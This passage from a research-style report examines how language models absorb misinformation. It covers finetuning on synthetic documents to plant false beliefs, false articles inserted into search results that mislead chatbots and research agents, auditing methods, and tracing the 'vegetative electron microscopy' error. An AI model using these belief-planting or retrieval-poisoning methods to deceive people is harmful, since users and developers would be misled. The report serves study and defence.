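The finetuned models used most of the planted claims in indirectly related tasks and defended them in argument, and the probe usually classified them as true. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test with another model, Qwen3-32B. The egregious claims did less well on these tests. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

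A stricter probe, designed to separate planted claims from true statements, detected most of the planted claims. It missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Belief in the false claims about later events is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers created them by reversing unexpected real events, and the false version was often already more plausible to the unmodified model. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers left ambiguous ones out of the score.

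In the experiment most relevant to labelling, every false document began with a warning. One version stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

Training on the documents raised the models' belief in the claim despite the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the same documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised the text as false.

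The researchers did prevent a model from believing the false facts by training it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend they were true. Later, without the instruction, the model no longer gave them as true. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not reliably prevent it, so it can't simply be used to label web pages.

### Reports that quote a falsehood to refute it

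These results are a reason for caution about fact-checks and threat reports that quote false claims, although Slocum and colleagues did not test such texts. Their documents opened with a warning and then supported the claim throughout, as does a hoax article reprinted in full under a "false" banner. A good fact-check repeatedly contradicts the claim and explains what is true instead, which should give the model much more to learn from.

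The bixonimania preprints resemble the test documents more closely, because at least one of them contained an admission that it was made up, followed by a detailed description of the disease. But there were only two preprints, and in the experiments belief usually began to appear only with 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Fact-checks also lose their warnings when a pipeline splits a long article, because the banner stays with the first passage and the reprinted hoax becomes a separate document. It is safer to leave out the reprinted text and keep the analysis. If a passage has to state the false claim, the correction should be in the same sentence, as in "Logs confirm theft at two hospitals, not at all 40 as a forum post claimed".

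### Why finetuning on one claim differs from pretraining

False documents made up half of the training set in these experiments. At 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents come to about 20 million tokens. In a corpus the size of TildeOpen's, their share would be

20 million / 2 trillion = 0.001%

The rest of a large corpus would also contain pages that contradict many false claims. In the experiments, the other half of the training set was ordinary web pages with no special connection to the subject. Finetuning also came after general training, so no later training could weaken the planted claim.

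Such narrow training has side effects. In an early version of the method, a model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio mentioned it when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each false document with a fixed tag reduced this problem with little loss of belief in the false claims.

The experiments show that a warning can fail when a model is trained on the same false claim thousands of times. They don't show that a single labelled page in an ordinary corpus will mislead a model, and the researchers did not test whether labels would work better in pretraining.

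### Whether models learn which sources to trust

When Slocum and colleagues changed the people and institutions named in their false documents, they found no sign that models learn by themselves to discount unreliable sources. Well-known names, invented names and no names at all led to the same level of belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

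Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on the other side in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training lines defined a string by stating whom it stood for, and each definition began with one of two meaningless tags.

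Definitions with tag A always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while definitions with tag B were always wrong. For example, if a line with tag A defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions and answers. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had. The model later answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had tag A.

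In effect, the model had learned from a source's record how much to absorb from that source's next statement. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. Similar effects appeared in other language models and in an image classifier.

When asked directly for the name a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new third tag than on those with tag A, which doesn't fit a simple account of trust. It may have learned to discount tag B more than to favour tag A, but the researchers write that they are unsure how to explain the result.

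Trust in a source could also lead a model to learn that source's errors. When the researchers made the tags 95% reliable, the model absorbed the occasional wrong definition with tag A more than the occasional correct one with tag B. If the same happens in ordinary training, a model would be more likely to learn a reputable publisher's rare errors than an obscure site's accurate corrections.

Differences in training data may explain why the two studies' results differ. The tags were accurate throughout thousands of training examples, whereas the model could not learn from the false documents of Slocum and colleagues that some institutions were more reliable than others. Training on 40,000 documents per claim may also have raised belief so high that a small effect of credibility could not be detected.

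It is uncertain whether models learn this way in real pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, and the effect weakened as they increased the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each update to its weights). Large training runs use big batches. TildeOpen's, for example, each contained about 4.7 million tokens.

If labels do help in training, they should work best when the builder words and places them the same way throughout the corpus and applies them consistently enough for the model to learn what they predict. The evidence for labelling is better when a text will be given to a model along with a question, because the models in Gracia's tests usually chose the corrected passage once each version had a date and a label. In a finetuning set, correcting or removing a known falsehood is safer than leaving it in with a warning.

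## Answering a question from retrieved secondary sources

A system that answers from retrieved documents can show the model a date and a label beside each passage, but it has to find the right passage first. Suppose a user asks how often AI-written phishing emails get past spam filters. The system can go wrong at any of four steps:

1. The search finds the faulty explainer, with its figure of 42 in 200, and misses the university group's paper.
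2. The search finds both but ranks the explainer first, and the model reads only the preview text under its title.
3. The model reads both pages and settles the conflict in favour of 42.
4. The model answers 42 and cites the paper, which has 24.

The user sees the same wrong number each time, but each fault needs a different repair. A better search index would fix the first fault but would not help with the third.

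### How six chatbots handled same-day news

The choice of search tool alone can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 was 16% more accurate with OpenAI's own search service than with the researchers' tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 42% less accurate with Anthropic's. The companies disclose too little about these services to explain the difference.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested complete commercial systems, each with its own web search. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from each service's articles about specific details, such as a figure or a place. Six chatbots each answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers.

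Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its lead of less than one percentage point over Grok 4 means little. The answer options also helped the models. When the researchers repeated the test on one day in April, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% without them. The lower figure is probably closer to what users get.

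Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. All three agreed in only 54.5% of cases, so the shares are approximate.

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The system found little or nothing relevant |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The system found a page on the subject with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The system had the right information but gave an answer that the software could not score |
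| Inference override | 8.2% | The model replaced the evidence with its own reasoning |
| Wrong entity | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation |
| Misreading | 3.3% | The model misread the correct page |
| Confused dates | 1.8% | The model mixed up periods or gave old information |
| Lost qualifier | 1.5% | The model dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed" |

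Retrieval failure and source divergence together account for 71.5% of the 1,497 errors, while misreading a correct page accounts for only 49 (3.3%). Lost qualifiers may be more common in ordinary use, because a multiple-choice answer gives a model few chances to drop one.

Source divergence is hard to notice because the answer matches a real page. For a Hindi question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English maritime reports, which the search ranked higher, gave 10–12%. The model accurately repeated the English figure. Other answers gave figures for crude oil imports when the article covered all imports, or for men only when the article counted both men and women.

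The study scored the answer about sailors as wrong because it differed from the BBC article. The English figure may still be correct, since the reports covered a different scope and period. The BBC article was probably also a secondary source for this number. The most useful answer would have given both figures and named the publisher of each.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 89–91% for the other languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy more to retrieval than to comprehension, because the models write and reason well in Hindi. They sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also carries more of the local news that the chatbots handled badly in every language. Source divergence made up a similar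 share of the errors in Hindi (38.5%) and on the French-language African service (39.5%).

### Previews and search rank

A model may find the right page in a search but not open it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

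Luna answered from previews alone in 53.6% of its searches. The researchers also gave Luna and several open models a fixed set of search results. Answers based only on previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, so a test of Gemma-4-31b is stronger evidence. The model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, endorsed 8 of 49 even with the page in the prompt. When it failed, the new club scored higher than the old one in earlier layers of the network, but the old club scored higher in the last layers.

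The effect of search rank is less clear. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when a false article appeared as the first result, while the accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the test both added the article and put it at the top.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search repeatedly and write long reports, and separately varied where false documents appeared in the search results. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the false documents came first and in 64.5% when they came last. For such agents, then, the presence of a false document matters far more than its rank. A chatbot that searches once and reads only the top previews may be more sensitive to order.

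### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines how models handle sources of very different quality, using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one pair, an agency's budget was $11 billion in the encyclopedia-style entry and $9.5 billion in a short story. Every document carried a web address or source label, and the prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

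The test has three tasks:

- Ignoring a dubious source. Only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
- Resolving a contradiction. A reliable and an unreliable document give different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one.
- Filtering a summary. The two documents contain different facts, and the model should leave out the unreliable one's.

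The table gives error rates when the unreliable document was a post from the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction or an unattributed rant.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

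O3's 28% comes from a single pairing, and its other error rates on contradictions were 8% or lower. Models that reason before answering did best on contradictions. Summaries included facts from Reddit 57–87% of the time, but Reddit posts are often accurate, so this is the most debatable part of the score.

All the models could identify the better sources when asked, but they did not reliably act on that ranking. They made far fewer errors when sources contradicted each other, which required telling good sources from bad. But when the bad source was the only one, most models copied it. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction "is creative writing, not a factual source", then mentioned in its summary a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the fan fiction.

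The scoring counts an answer that gives both numbers as wrong, even though naming both sources can be the best response to a real conflict. It also counts "I don't know" as an error on contradictions. Gemini gave that answer in 22% of cases in a version based on real news articles, although it described the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

### Whether newer models do better

The SMeL scores are for models from 2025, and tests on some 2026 models show similar weaknesses. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks whose answers an agent must work out from records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Certificates, schedules and delivery logs point to Brindle Components. The researchers then added one trade article naming a different supplier and left the records in place.

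| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

In an analysis of one GPT-5.4 run, the agent retrieved at least one true record in all 100 tasks, but it searched less after the false article appeared, 4.5 times per task on average instead of 7.1. *DRNOISE* separates stopping early from ignoring the evidence with a formula:

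P(false answer) = (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁

GPT-5.4 gave the false answer in 8 of 100 tasks when the prompt contained all the records and the false article. When it had to search, it gave the false answer in 84% of the tasks that it could otherwise solve. If it used refutations equally well in both settings, it found enough to refute the false claim before stopping in at most about 17% of those searches, which would make stopping early the main problem. That assumption is doubtful because in two of the three searches that the researchers examined closely, the agent had already retrieved a clear refutation.

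*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a gap between judging a source and using it, much like the SMeL result. In one scenario, an analyst claims that 75% of customers stay, based on a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 1.7 percentage points, so the interval is impossibly narrow. When asked to review the claim on its own, all six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

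The researchers then put such claims in a conversation with three other sources and asked for an estimate. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), Opus scored 0.67 when the analyst's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid.

In Pradhan and Goley's table, a checklist of statistical errors reduced the strongest models' reliance on impossible statistics more than on valid ones, although they conclude that prompts produce only blanket scepticism. GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 on impossible statistics and 0.04 on valid ones. For Opus, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. Such a checklist is unrealistic, however, because it names the errors in advance. Having a model rate its sources first may achieve little. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), that step raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 85.03 to 85.19.

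### What a citation adds

A link does not show that the model used the page well. Among the six chatbots Suzgun and colleagues tested, those that cited more often were not right more often. GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of answers and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave one least often, in 84.7%, and ranked third. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider and that more searching lowered it.

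*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) distinguishes between whether a cited page supports the claim and whether it is the right page to cite. Showing a small model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%, but did not help the model find better sources. The sailors answer would pass a check for support if the model cited the English report. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source together.

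### Rules for weighing retrieved pages

The system should open the primary source and prefer it to secondary accounts. In *DRNOISE*, when the benchmark's false summary was present, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two prompts that told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64. The added summary in that benchmark is always false, so these prompts partly reveal the answer, and the gain would probably be smaller on the open web. Zhu and colleagues tried a more general prompt that asked for primary sources or independent evidence on important claims. It reduced the adoption of false conclusions but did not eliminate it.

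The model should see each page's date and publisher. The PayPal page came from the company itself, so a rule based on publisher alone would have accepted it. A date would have given the model a reason to look further, and date labels helped models choose corrected passages in Gracia's tests. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables with invented sources. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts. Forged labels can therefore mislead a model. In *DRNOISE*, presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post reduced the rate of false answers from 84% to 54%, but presenting it as an official audit report did as much damage as the trade article.

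Copies of one report should count as one source. When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same social media table twice, every model switched to it from the government's version, even if both copies came from the same account. When they merged two agreeing accounts into one table that named both, the models mostly kept to the government's version. Zhu and colleagues found that adding more false documents after the first had little effect. Their agents already adopted the false conclusion in more than half of reports after a single document, so repetition may have had less room to increase that rate.

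Merging has a cost, because two separate studies with the same result are stronger evidence than one. The system should therefore group pages by the origin of the claim, as in the tracing steps earlier, and not merely by similar wording. For the phishing question, the model might receive this:

| Publisher and date | Origin of the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| University group, March 2025 | Its own test of one filter | 24 of 200 |
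| Technology site, April 2025, and nine sites that copied it | The group's paper | 42 of 200 |
| Rival vendor, forty pages, no dates | None given | Nine in ten |

Ten of the pages now count as a misreport of the group's paper, and the vendor's forty as a single unsupported claim.

A system should abstain when it finds only weak sources, which is likely in a data void. Models seldom do this unprompted. Even when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although two of the 13 gave it more than half of the probability in at least one version of the test. A system that abstains can still tell the user what it found, for example, "The only page found is an anonymous forum post, which gives no source."

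The same rule applies when the question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". For example, one question credited the Heritage Foundation with a figure that came from the Center for Progressive Reform. GPT-5 accepted the false premises in 64% of cases. Abstaining too often is also a problem, as when Gemini refused to answer even though a Reuters article had the answer.

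### When a secondary publication is the better source

Preferring primary sources works badly when primary studies disagree. Suppose three groups test how many AI-written phishing emails get through email filters, and find 4%, 12% and 30%. A system that retrieves one paper will report only that paper's figure. A good review would report all three and explain which filter each figure came from. Studies of quotation errors in medicine also disagree. Those that Baethge and Jergas combined varied so widely that the pooled estimate, given with its range, answers a general question better than any single study.

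The system should give a review this preference only if the review explains how its authors searched for and chose studies, gives the date the search ended and reports the individual results. The system should also look for primary studies published after that date. It should not count the review and the studies inside it as separate evidence, since that would bring back the problem of copies.

An independent account can also be better than a primary source with serious faults. Someone asking what share of ransomware attacks use AI would have learned more from Gooding's criticism of the working paper than from the paper itself. For current EU law, the consolidated text is safer than the act as first published.

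Accurate summaries also spare the model work that it may get wrong. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 failed to reach the right answer from the records in about 18% of the tasks, even without a false article among its sources. With a false article present, replacing one set of records with an accurate report that stated the answer raised its score from 12 to 63 out of 100. It still gave the false answer in 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false article. A retrieval system should therefore supply a good summary together with the records behind it, so that the model or a person can check one against the other.

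## Auditing a model's answers and tracing an error to its source

A system can follow every rule for weighing retrieved pages and still repeat a falsehood, so auditors need to test its answers. The two Pravda audits produced figures of 33% and 5% largely because they used different kinds of questions. Auditors can avoid that kind of ambiguity by settling the design before they ask any questions.

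The auditor starts with a list of errors in explainers, surveys or threat reports, each already checked against its primary source. For each error, the auditor records the incorrect claim, the correct version and the document that contains the error. In the phishing example, the incorrect count is 42 of 200 messages and the correct count is 24.

1. Write a neutral and a leading question for each claim. "How many of the 200 messages got past the filter?" is neutral. "Why did the filter miss 42 of the 200 messages?" assumes the error. Neutral questions are closer to what an ordinary user would ask, and leading ones measure how readily the model accepts a mistake, so the two results need separate percentages.
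2. Add control questions about undisputed facts in the same documents, such as the month of the test. A model that fails these just as often may simply know little about the subject.
3. Put every question to the model several times, each time in a new conversation, because models choose their words partly at random.
4. Ask everything once with web search off and once with it on, using the same version of the model within a few days.
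5. Write down how to classify the answers, and have two people classify them separately.

An audit needs more categories than "right" and "wrong". A model can give the correct figure, the known error, both, or some other wrong figure. It can also mention the error in order to reject it, or decline to answer. The known error is the most useful category for tracing, because an answer of 42, the known error, probably came from the faulty explainer or a copy of it, whereas an answer of 31 was probably made up. The auditor also has to decide in advance how to count hedged answers, which NewsGuard counted as repeating a claim.

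### An invented audit of 40 claims

Suppose an auditor tests one chatbot on 40 such claims and 40 control questions, asking each question five times in each setting. A claim counts as an error in a setting if at least three of the five answers give the known error.

| Questions | What the auditor counted | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims, neutral wording | The known error | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
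| Disputed claims, neutral wording | Any other wrong answer | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Disputed claims, leading wording | The known error | 15 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Control questions | Any wrong answer | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The chatbot gets the control questions wrong about as often as it gives miscellaneous wrong answers to the disputed ones. This looks like its ordinary error rate, and the known errors are in addition to it.

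Six of 40 is 15%, but a sample of 40 leaves a lot of uncertainty. A standard 95% interval for a share p of n claims, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.15 and n = 40, the interval runs from 7% to 29%. An auditor who instead treated the 200 answers as 200 separate cases would get 11% to 21%. That interval is too narrow, because five runs of one question mostly produce the same answer five times. More claims would make the estimate more precise, but more runs would hardly help.

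To compare the two search settings, the auditor should check each claim under both. Suppose four claims were wrong under both settings, two only with search off, and ten only with search on. If search made no difference, the twelve claims that changed should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as two to ten would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The ten errors that appeared only with search on most likely came from retrieved pages. The six that appeared with search off, including the four that appeared under both settings, came from the model's parameters and were either learned in training or invented.

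This comparison is imperfect because turning search off in a commercial product may also change the hidden instructions or even the model. Some products don't let users turn search off.

The two coders will disagree on some answers. Imagine that, for the 200 neutral answers with search on, both mark 60 as the known error and 124 as something else, while one coder alone marks six and the other alone marks ten. They agree on 92% of answers. But most answers are not errors, so two careless coders would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

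κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders mark 33% and 35% of answers as errors, so their expected chance agreement is 0.33 × 0.35 + 0.67 × 0.65 ≈ 0.55. Their observed agreement is 0.92, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.55)/0.45 ≈ 0.82, a value many researchers would accept. A third person can settle the 16 disagreements. A low kappa usually means that the rule needs rewriting.

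An error that came through search is easier to trace. The auditor saves the pages the system retrieved, since they may change, and finds the one with the error. The auditor then repeats the question several times with that page blocked. If the answer changes in most runs, the page was responsible. If it stays the same, the system may have found a copy.

### Searching the training text

If the developer has published the training data, a checker can search it for the wording of errors that appear with search off. For *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy built a searchable index of about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text, which a Swiss project had filtered for training a language model. Like a book's index, it lists where each word occurs, giving every document and the position within it. A checker can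 search for an exact phrase, allow a word or two between the search terms, or tolerate spelling mistakes.

According to the abstract, every search returns results in under two seconds. But the paper's table gives an average of 3.5 seconds for misspelling-tolerant searches of the German text, which is still fast enough for an audit.

A search hit shows only that a page contains the words, so counting hits can overstate how much misinformation a dataset holds. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched English web pages that had passed an educational-quality filter for "vaccines cause autism", the top result of the broadest search was a parenting site explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. Of the nine excerpts they print, two assert the link, five reject or criticise it and two report on court cases.

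The standard search index reduces words to their stems and drops very common ones. If the list of dropped words includes "not", as the search software's default English list does, a search for "vaccines do not cause autism" can also match "vaccines do indeed cause autism". An exact-match search avoids this.

For the open OLMo models, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, automated the whole search. Their tool takes a model's answer and finds stretches of it that occur word for word in the model's training data, which for one model amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in three main stages:

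1. From every starting point in the answer, the software finds the longest run of words that also occurs somewhere in the training data. It can do this quickly because the developers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so each lookup is like finding a word in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length, or 23 runs for an average answer of 458 tokens.
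3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole question and answer.

All this takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and a user could open a training document with the same words and see its original web address. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

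Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat the paper's own method on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind on those longer than 15, because every changed name broke a match in two. Matches would break up in the same way if ten writers had each retold the phishing study in their own words. OLMoTrace also ends a match at a full stop, which may split a figure such as 80.83%. It works best on short, unusual phrases that people copy exactly.

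### How "vegetative electron microscopy" got into print

An electron microscope makes images with a beam of electrons. A common type, the scanning electron microscope, moves the beam across a sample's surface. "Vegetative electron microscopy" isn't a real technique, but a Google Scholar search in April 2025 found the term in 22 papers.

Retraction Watch reported the story in February 2025. A Russian chemist who posts under a pseudonym had noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper on wastewater and pointed it out on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, searched for other examples. Most of those he found had authors from Iran.

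Magazinov also found the words in a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative cell wall" in the left column was directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that read straight across the scanned page would have produced "vegetative electron microscopy". He speculated that an AI model had learned the phrase from such a scan and put it into machine-written text, which other researchers then plagiarised.

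Readers of the article suggested a simpler explanation, that a typing error in Persian or a translation error produced the English phrase without AI. The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot in Persian script. The site took up this idea in a follow-up, which it excerpted on the same page as Retraction Watch's *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025).

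The phrase in the Iranian papers probably came from the translation error. Two of the papers used it in 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the first model known to produce it. Commenters on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Language Hat, noticed that many of the papers print the abbreviation "SEM" right after the phrase, which makes sense only if the authors meant "scanning". When the publisher MDPI corrected one of the papers, it replaced "vegetative" with "scanning".

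But the scanning error is also real. Someone checking a doubtful translation could have searched for the English phrase, found the 1959 article and concluded that the term existed. The two errors may therefore have reinforced each other, although nobody has shown that they did.

### The publisher's defence

Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. Elsevier at first defended a February 2024 paper in *Industrial Crops and Products*. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures".

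That explanation doesn't fit the sample, which was cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. Retraction Watch also pointed out that the paper's senior author was an editor at the same journal. Elsevier later issued a correction.

Retraction Watch appears to have made a mistake of its own when it described the 2024 paper as having "purportedly used" the technique. A commenter on Language Hat reported that the paper is a literature review and that the sentence containing the phrase summarises a 2011 study by Moosavi and Yousefi. Another commenter wrote that the 2011 study had used scanning electron microscopy. These are unverified blog comments, but anyone with access to both papers can check them. If they are right, a survey article misnamed the method of a study it cited, its publisher defended the wrong name, and Retraction Watch, which exposed the problem, attributed the microscopy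 to the wrong paper.

### Which models completed the phrase

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri tested whether language models had learned a nonsense phrase that came from a scanning error (*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, April 2025). They traced the error to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*, then gave models snippets of those papers and checked whether each model continued with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible.

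GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, a screenshot shows the phrase in the 17 most probable continuations, at 2.2 times the probability of the best alternative. Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known about each model's training data and named Common Crawl as the "most likely" route.

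A completion test is useful because it needs no access to the training data. It is strongest when the model reproduces an error that nobody would make independently, and two unrelated columns joined in the middle of a sentence come close to that. The conclusion that GPT-3 had met the phrase in training is therefore well supported. The further conclusions are less certain, for several reasons:

- GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in size as well as in training data, and larger models memorise more. GPT-2 could have seen the phrase and failed to learn it. BERT is a different kind of model, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.
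- Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens, according to Altemir Marinas and colleagues, so it would be the best guess for almost anything the model had learned. Snoswell and colleagues inferred the route and did not report finding the page in the archive.
- The Iranian papers of 2017 and 2019 were available before GPT-3 came out, so the model could have learned the phrase from them. If it can also continue the rest of the badly joined page, the scan is the likelier source. If it produces the phrase after an ordinary sentence about examining a material, the modern papers are.
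- The article does not state how many snippets the researchers tried or how often they ran each one. It also describes no control, such as text from another two-column page joined in the same way.

In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute said the team could trace the phrase to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named the dataset in its GPT-3 paper. Tracing errors this way also works only for those that somebody has already noticed.

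Freethink wrote that the team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory that a model learned the phrase from the scan and then put it into the Iranian papers. The tests support the first part of the theory but provide no evidence for the second. The second part can't explain the papers from 2017 and 2019, though some later authors may well have used a chatbot. The headline also overstates the result, because a model that continues a passage from the 1950s won't necessarily tell a user that the technique exists. An auditor would have to ask the models about the technique to find out, and those in the study are now old.

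A failed completion test, like DFRLab's with Reliable Russian News, is weak evidence that a site was missing from the training data, because a model may learn a site's claims without being able to reproduce its pages.

### Why deleting the phrase would backfire

Deleting every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" from the next training corpus, the obvious fix, would also delete the pages that explain the error. Snoswell and colleagues point out that their own article would be removed. So would Retraction Watch's reports and any correction notice that quotes the phrase in order to replace it. A model trained on the remaining pages would have no information that the phrase is a mistake, and the phrase could still appear later in a user's document or a search result.

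The filter would also discard two papers from the 1950s because of one badly scanned line, while missing "vegetative electron microscope" and other variants.

With so few documents, a person can handle each one separately. The 1950s papers need to be rescanned one column at a time. In a modern paper, "scanning" can replace "vegetative" once someone confirms that the authors used an SEM. The articles about the mistake can stay as they are. Handling a phrase in 22 papers and some news reports this way would take perhaps a day, but it would be impossible for an error on a million pages.

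### Ranking documents by their likely contribution

Attribution methods are meant to find the source of an answer even when the wording has changed. *TRAK* (2023) describes fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Influence functions, a classical approach, estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. Liu and colleagues reject this approach for training data of trillions of tokens because it would take too much computing power.

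The usual tests of tracing methods can't confirm that a particular document caused a model's answer. In the test that *TRAK* uses, researchers finetune a model on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts that it gets right only after finetuning. A tracing method scores well if it finds the abstracts that express those facts. This is a reasonable proxy for causation, but an abstract can express a fact that the model learned from a different abstract.

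In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) set up a harder test with documents that no model could have seen. Three language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and ideas that do not exist. The researchers trained nine open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on these articles and rewritten versions. They then asked questions with short answers and tested whether various methods could find the article behind each answer.

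They also included decoys, which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but removed or altered the facts needed for the answer. For the phishing study, a decoy would be an explainer that names the group and the filter but leaves out how many messages got through. A method that only matches topics would rank this decoy highly.

The score, Recall@10, is the share of answers for which the right article or a faithful rewrite appears among the ten highest-ranked documents. The "best text search" in the table is whichever of eleven methods scored highest for each model and question type. The trained ranker is a small network that learned from answers paired with their true sources.

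| How the researchers asked | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
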